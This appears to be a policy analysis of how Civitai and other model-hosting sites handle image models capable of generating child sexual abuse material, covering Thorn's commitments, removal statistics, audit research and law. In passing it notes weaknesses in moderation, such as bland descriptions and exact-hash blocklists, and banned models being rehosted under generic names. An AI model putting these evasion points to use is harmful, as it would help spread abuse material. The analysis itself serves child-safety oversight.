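Civitai trains no models, so Portnoff and Simpson found no gap in its stress testing or training data. The hobbyists who could test the models it hosts have not signed the commitments. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues describe the same problem across the field, where safety work mostly addresses companies, while hobbyists may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to keep safeguards in place.

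Civitai's answer that it has no training data is a little too simple, because it runs a service that trains LoRA files on pictures its users upload. The users choose the pictures, but Civitai can inspect them. Thorn counts this screening under a different promise, to fight abuse material on a company's own platform.

### How Civitai screens fine-tuned models

Civitai says it screens every dataset sent to its LoRA service, using metadata, Hive's moderation tools and human review. It looks for CSAM and photorealistic pictures of minors. If a dataset contains any depiction of a minor, Civitai also checks it for adult sexual content. By April 2025 it had found 74 instances of CSAM in these datasets and reported them all to NCMEC. Civitai says it audited 100% of datasets, but that figure doesn't measure how much the checks missed.

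Two other signatories had done less. Invoke had no CSAM detection for images that users uploaded for training, and Mistral AI had no measures to stop users from fine-tuning its models for abuse.

But people can train a model at home and upload only the finished file, so Civitai never sees the training pictures. It has to judge the model by its description, tags, filename and sample images, which its own software and Hive's tools check for signs of minors. Where it can, it also considers the prompts used, because some models produce harmful images only for particular prompts. These checks can catch a model openly advertised for abuse, but they reveal much less about one with a bland description and innocent samples.

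Civitai therefore relies heavily on user reports. By April 2025, it had received 13,156 reports of child-safety violations involving models. Anyone reporting a model must show that it made the offending image. This protects uploaders from false accusations, but a law-abiding user cannot run a suspicious model to collect the evidence and would have to rely on images someone else had already made.

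Once Civitai confirms a report, it removes the model and adds the file's fingerprint to an internal list, which blocks anyone from uploading the same file again. In October 2024 Portnoff pointed out that Civitai did not look for other copies already on the site. By the time of the annual report, it was searching for them daily. But an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint matches only exact copies, so, as Kale and colleagues note, it misses a file with even minor modifications.

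Portnoff also wanted Civitai to add its concept-suppressing SPMs to downloadable models where necessary, as well as to the models it runs for on-site generation. By the time of the annual report, Civitai had applied its approach to one series of models and was testing it on the wider Stable Diffusion 1.5 family.

### What the removal figures show

Both of Thorn's reports give figures counted from when Civitai joined the commitments in April 2024.

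| Measure | Report to October 2024 | Report to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models removed as capable of producing AIG-CSAM or CSEM | Estimated 5 to 10 a month | 282 |
| Of those, models restored with mitigations | 1 | 15 |
| Models removed as optimised for AIG-CSAM | Estimated 5 to 10 a month | 258 |
| Blocked uploads of models optimised for AIG-CSAM | Over 400 | 380 |

The 282 and the 258 probably include many of the same models, since Civitai gave an identical estimate for both in October. Adding them together would probably count many models twice. Removals seem to have sped up. At ten a month, there would have been about 60 by October, leaving more than 200 for the following six months. The new daily search may explain some of the increase.

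The figures for blocked uploads contradict each other, because a running total cannot fall from over 400 to 380. The earlier number may have been a rough estimate, or Civitai may have changed what it counted, but neither report explains the difference. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites the October figure as a sign that takedowns can work when a platform enforces its rules proactively.

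Even accurate totals would not show what share of abusive models Civitai finds. A rise in removals could mean better detection or more abusive uploads, and Civitai does not test a sample of the models that nobody has reported.

### Models that nobody tests

As of the annual report, Civitai did not assess whether new models could produce abuse material before hosting them. It had no process for assessing models already on the site, and it still hosted derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without mitigations. Civitai conceded that without formal testing, it might take longer to detect models that break its rules.

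Civitai said that no technology existed to test uploaded models automatically and that it lacked the hardware to test so many. It had considered running each model on an isolated group of machines with a fixed set of prompts, then scanning the results automatically. In 2024 it hoped to have a beta version "later this year". The annual report, published in October 2025, again gives "later this year" as the target.

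Portnoff suggested some less demanding measures in the meantime, including using the tags that uploaders already supply. She cited research that found a correlation of 0.17 between deepfake models and sexual content on Civitai, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is weak, but it might help Civitai decide which models to examine first.

Another proposal was to ask uploaders how they had cleaned their training data. Civitai worried that publishing the answers would show offenders which models lacked safeguards. Portnoff suggested using the answers to decide whether to host a model, and rejecting uploads whose answers were vague or seemed false. This seems a good response, since the answers need not be public. Some uploaders would lie convincingly, but the question would at least make the others think about their data.

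### Legal limits on testing, and a new audit method

Civitai's plan to test models with prompts also has a legal problem, because the US ban on making CSAM applies to hosts as well as developers. Even an unsuccessful attempt is illegal, as Meta pointed out to Thorn. A host could test with legal stand-ins, as Stability AI does with adult content, but the same limitations would apply. According to Kale and colleagues, using current techniques to recover a model's training images also breaks US law, because they rely on prompting for the illegal material.

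In July 2026 researchers at MIT and Thorn announced a way to audit LoRA files, a type of model add-on, without generating images, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Roughly speaking, the researchers feed random numbers into the model, measure at several points how the add-on changes its internal calculations, and average the measurements to get a profile of the add-on. They use this profile to judge whether someone has specialised the model for abuse. The model never runs to the end, so it doesn't produce an image.

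The researchers tested the method on add-ons for three types of model. Some of the add-ons were known to produce CSAM, while others produced different harmful images or safe ones. The method identified the CSAM add-ons with 100% accuracy. This result weakens Civitai's explanation for not testing, because the method is automated and the researchers expect it to be relatively cheap to use at scale.

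How well the method would work on a large hosting site is less certain. The announcement does not say how many add-ons the researchers tested or how often the method might flag a harmless one. If a site received 10,000 harmless add-ons a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would give its staff 100 of them to review.

The method is also meant to detect add-ons specialised for abuse, but Civitai's hosting promise covers any model that generates AIG-CSAM, including a general-purpose one. An audit of LoRA files would not show whether the base model is safe. It would be most useful for finding purpose-built add-ons before anyone can download them.

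### What researchers have found on hosting sites

The larger studies of derivative models mostly concern adults. Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which had almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% were LoRA files. Some models depicted people who were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

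The researchers then looked more closely at 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions and judged that 2,083 were meant to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the study did not test what the models could do.

The study found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic images of minors, and concluded that Civitai seemed to enforce its ban on them well. But the researchers warned that people usually share child abuse material in more restricted settings, which they did not study. They would also have missed a model whose description hid its purpose.

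A broader study, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), searched eight hosting and archive sites for image models that uploaders openly advertised for purposes the sites restrict. It used 99 keywords drawn from the sites' policies and had GPT-5 classify the results. By the end of May 2026, it had identified 23,947 models, including 10,678 on Civitai. It placed 1,105 of the total in a category for minors in sexual contexts.

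The total covers several categories of harmful models, not only child-abuse models. About three-quarters of the models involved sexual or nude content, mostly in categories that do not mention minors, and more than a third involved copyrighted characters. The researchers counted different versions and copies of a model separately. Human experts checked a sample of 500 and found that about 88% of the harmful labels were correct, but this figure covers all categories, and accuracy for the category on minors could differ. The researchers do not report how many of the 1,105 were on Civitai. They could also have missed models whose uploaders avoided the keywords, so the true number may be higher.

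Of the 22,135 models in the study that disclosed what they were built on, about 86% came from Stability AI's Stable Diffusion family, including models descended from Stable Diffusion XL. Only 11 used Stable Diffusion 3.5, which the company released after it signed the commitments. Better safeguards may have made the newer model less useful for these purposes, or hobbyists may have preferred other models. A fair comparison would account for how often people fine-tune each base model for harmless purposes.

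### Banned models return elsewhere

When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised to save copies, and 404 Media later found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, under generic names that concealed their purpose. Most depicted female celebrities, so this too is evidence about adults' likenesses, not child abuse material.

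404 Media found the copies with the help of two University of Zurich researchers, who had recorded at least 50,000 such models that Civitai deleted. The copies are therefore at most about a tenth of the deleted models. This suggests that many of the rest became harder to find after the ban, although they may still exist on other sites or on private computers.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment. 404 Media saw nothing in Hugging Face's rules that explicitly banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues thought such models probably broke a rule against publishing content without the consent of the people represented. If outsiders cannot agree on what the rule means, moderators may struggle to apply it consistently.

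Hugging Face attracted more criticism in July 2026, when *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported on another investigation. According to the article's summary, researchers found that "the majority of its models" would generate non-consensual deepfakes. This cannot be true of everything on Hugging Face, since only about 50,000 of the more than 1.2 million models there in the earlier Oxford study were text-to-image models. The headline concerns adults, so the investigation is not evidence of how many models there can produce CSAM.

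Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern at an archive that indexes models from other sites. Of the 8,318 models they identified there, 997 had disappeared from Civitai after a ban but were still available through the archive. That is 12% of those 8,318 models and about 4% of the 23,947 in the full study, although the paper's summary appears to apply the 12% figure to the full study.

The researchers also saw a sudden increase in models at the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. The timing suggests that people were copying models in bulk to get around the new rules. The number of new models on Civitai that met the study's criteria fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

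### Can a promise bind a released model?

The argument against relying on promises is that nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards in them. Invoke acknowledged some of this when it told Thorn that its open-source tool received far more testing than is normal in the industry, but that people also used it in ways the company "cannot fully control".

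The case for openness rests on the harmless hobbyists who, according to Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, make up most of its users. Restrictions on open models would affect them too, and some would lose a hobby without having harmed anyone. This is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow, but a much weaker argument against testing models before hosting them, because most hobbyists would lose little if Civitai checked their files first.

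Supporters of the commitments can still expect safeguards to reduce harm, even though old copies will survive. Cleaner data can make a new base model less capable of producing harmful images from the start. Kale and colleagues cite research suggesting that an image model needs a certain number of examples before it can combine concepts, so even imperfect cleaning might help. But nobody knows how much cleaning would guarantee safety. Research into models that resist harmful fine-tuning is also at an early stage, partly because testing that resistance often requires training on the harmful material.

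Duties on hosts probably have a more immediate effect. A small number of people upload many of the models, and one user accounted for 975 of the celebrity models in the Oxford study. Banning such a user could stop a large supply of new models on that site, although people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. A host can also make a model harder to use without removing it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face handled a language model trained on posts from a forum known for hate speech. The company's chief executive first suggested adding warnings and disabling the features that let people try the model with one click, but the company eventually blocked access altogether.

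One user objected to that decision, arguing that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale agree that models can serve good and bad purposes, but they still see hosts as a useful place for regulation, provided the hosts act carefully and proportionately. That seems right for Civitai. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on private computers limit what any host can achieve, but they are not a good reason for Civitai to keep offering unmitigated derivatives to new users.

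### How the promise compares with the law

In early 2024 Gorwa and Veale wrote that hosting sites for models operated in "a sort of regulatory vacuum". There are more rules now, but many of them deal with illegal images or with what a host does after a complaint. Civitai has gone further by promising to minimise its hosting of models that can generate AIG-CSAM.

US federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM when they learn of it, but not to search for it. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover the models used to make the images.

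The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024 and requires them to have a system for handling notices about illegal content. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Mistral AI told Thorn that the AI Act makes assessing models a legal requirement, but the strictest testing duties apply only to the most powerful models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hobbyist's LoRA uses far less, so these duties, like the voluntary commitments, would normally not apply to its maker.

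European lawmakers have also considered banning the tools themselves. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. The vote set Parliament's position for negotiations with national governments but did not change the law.

British law already covers AI images of child abuse that look like photographs, and the Online Safety Act has required services to tackle illegal content since March 2025. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Once passed and in force, the offence would apply to hobbyists who build such models and to sites that knowingly supply them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let authorised organisations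 test whether models can generate CSAM. American developers had no comparable permission in July 2026, when WebWire described generating CSAM as illegal "regardless of intent".
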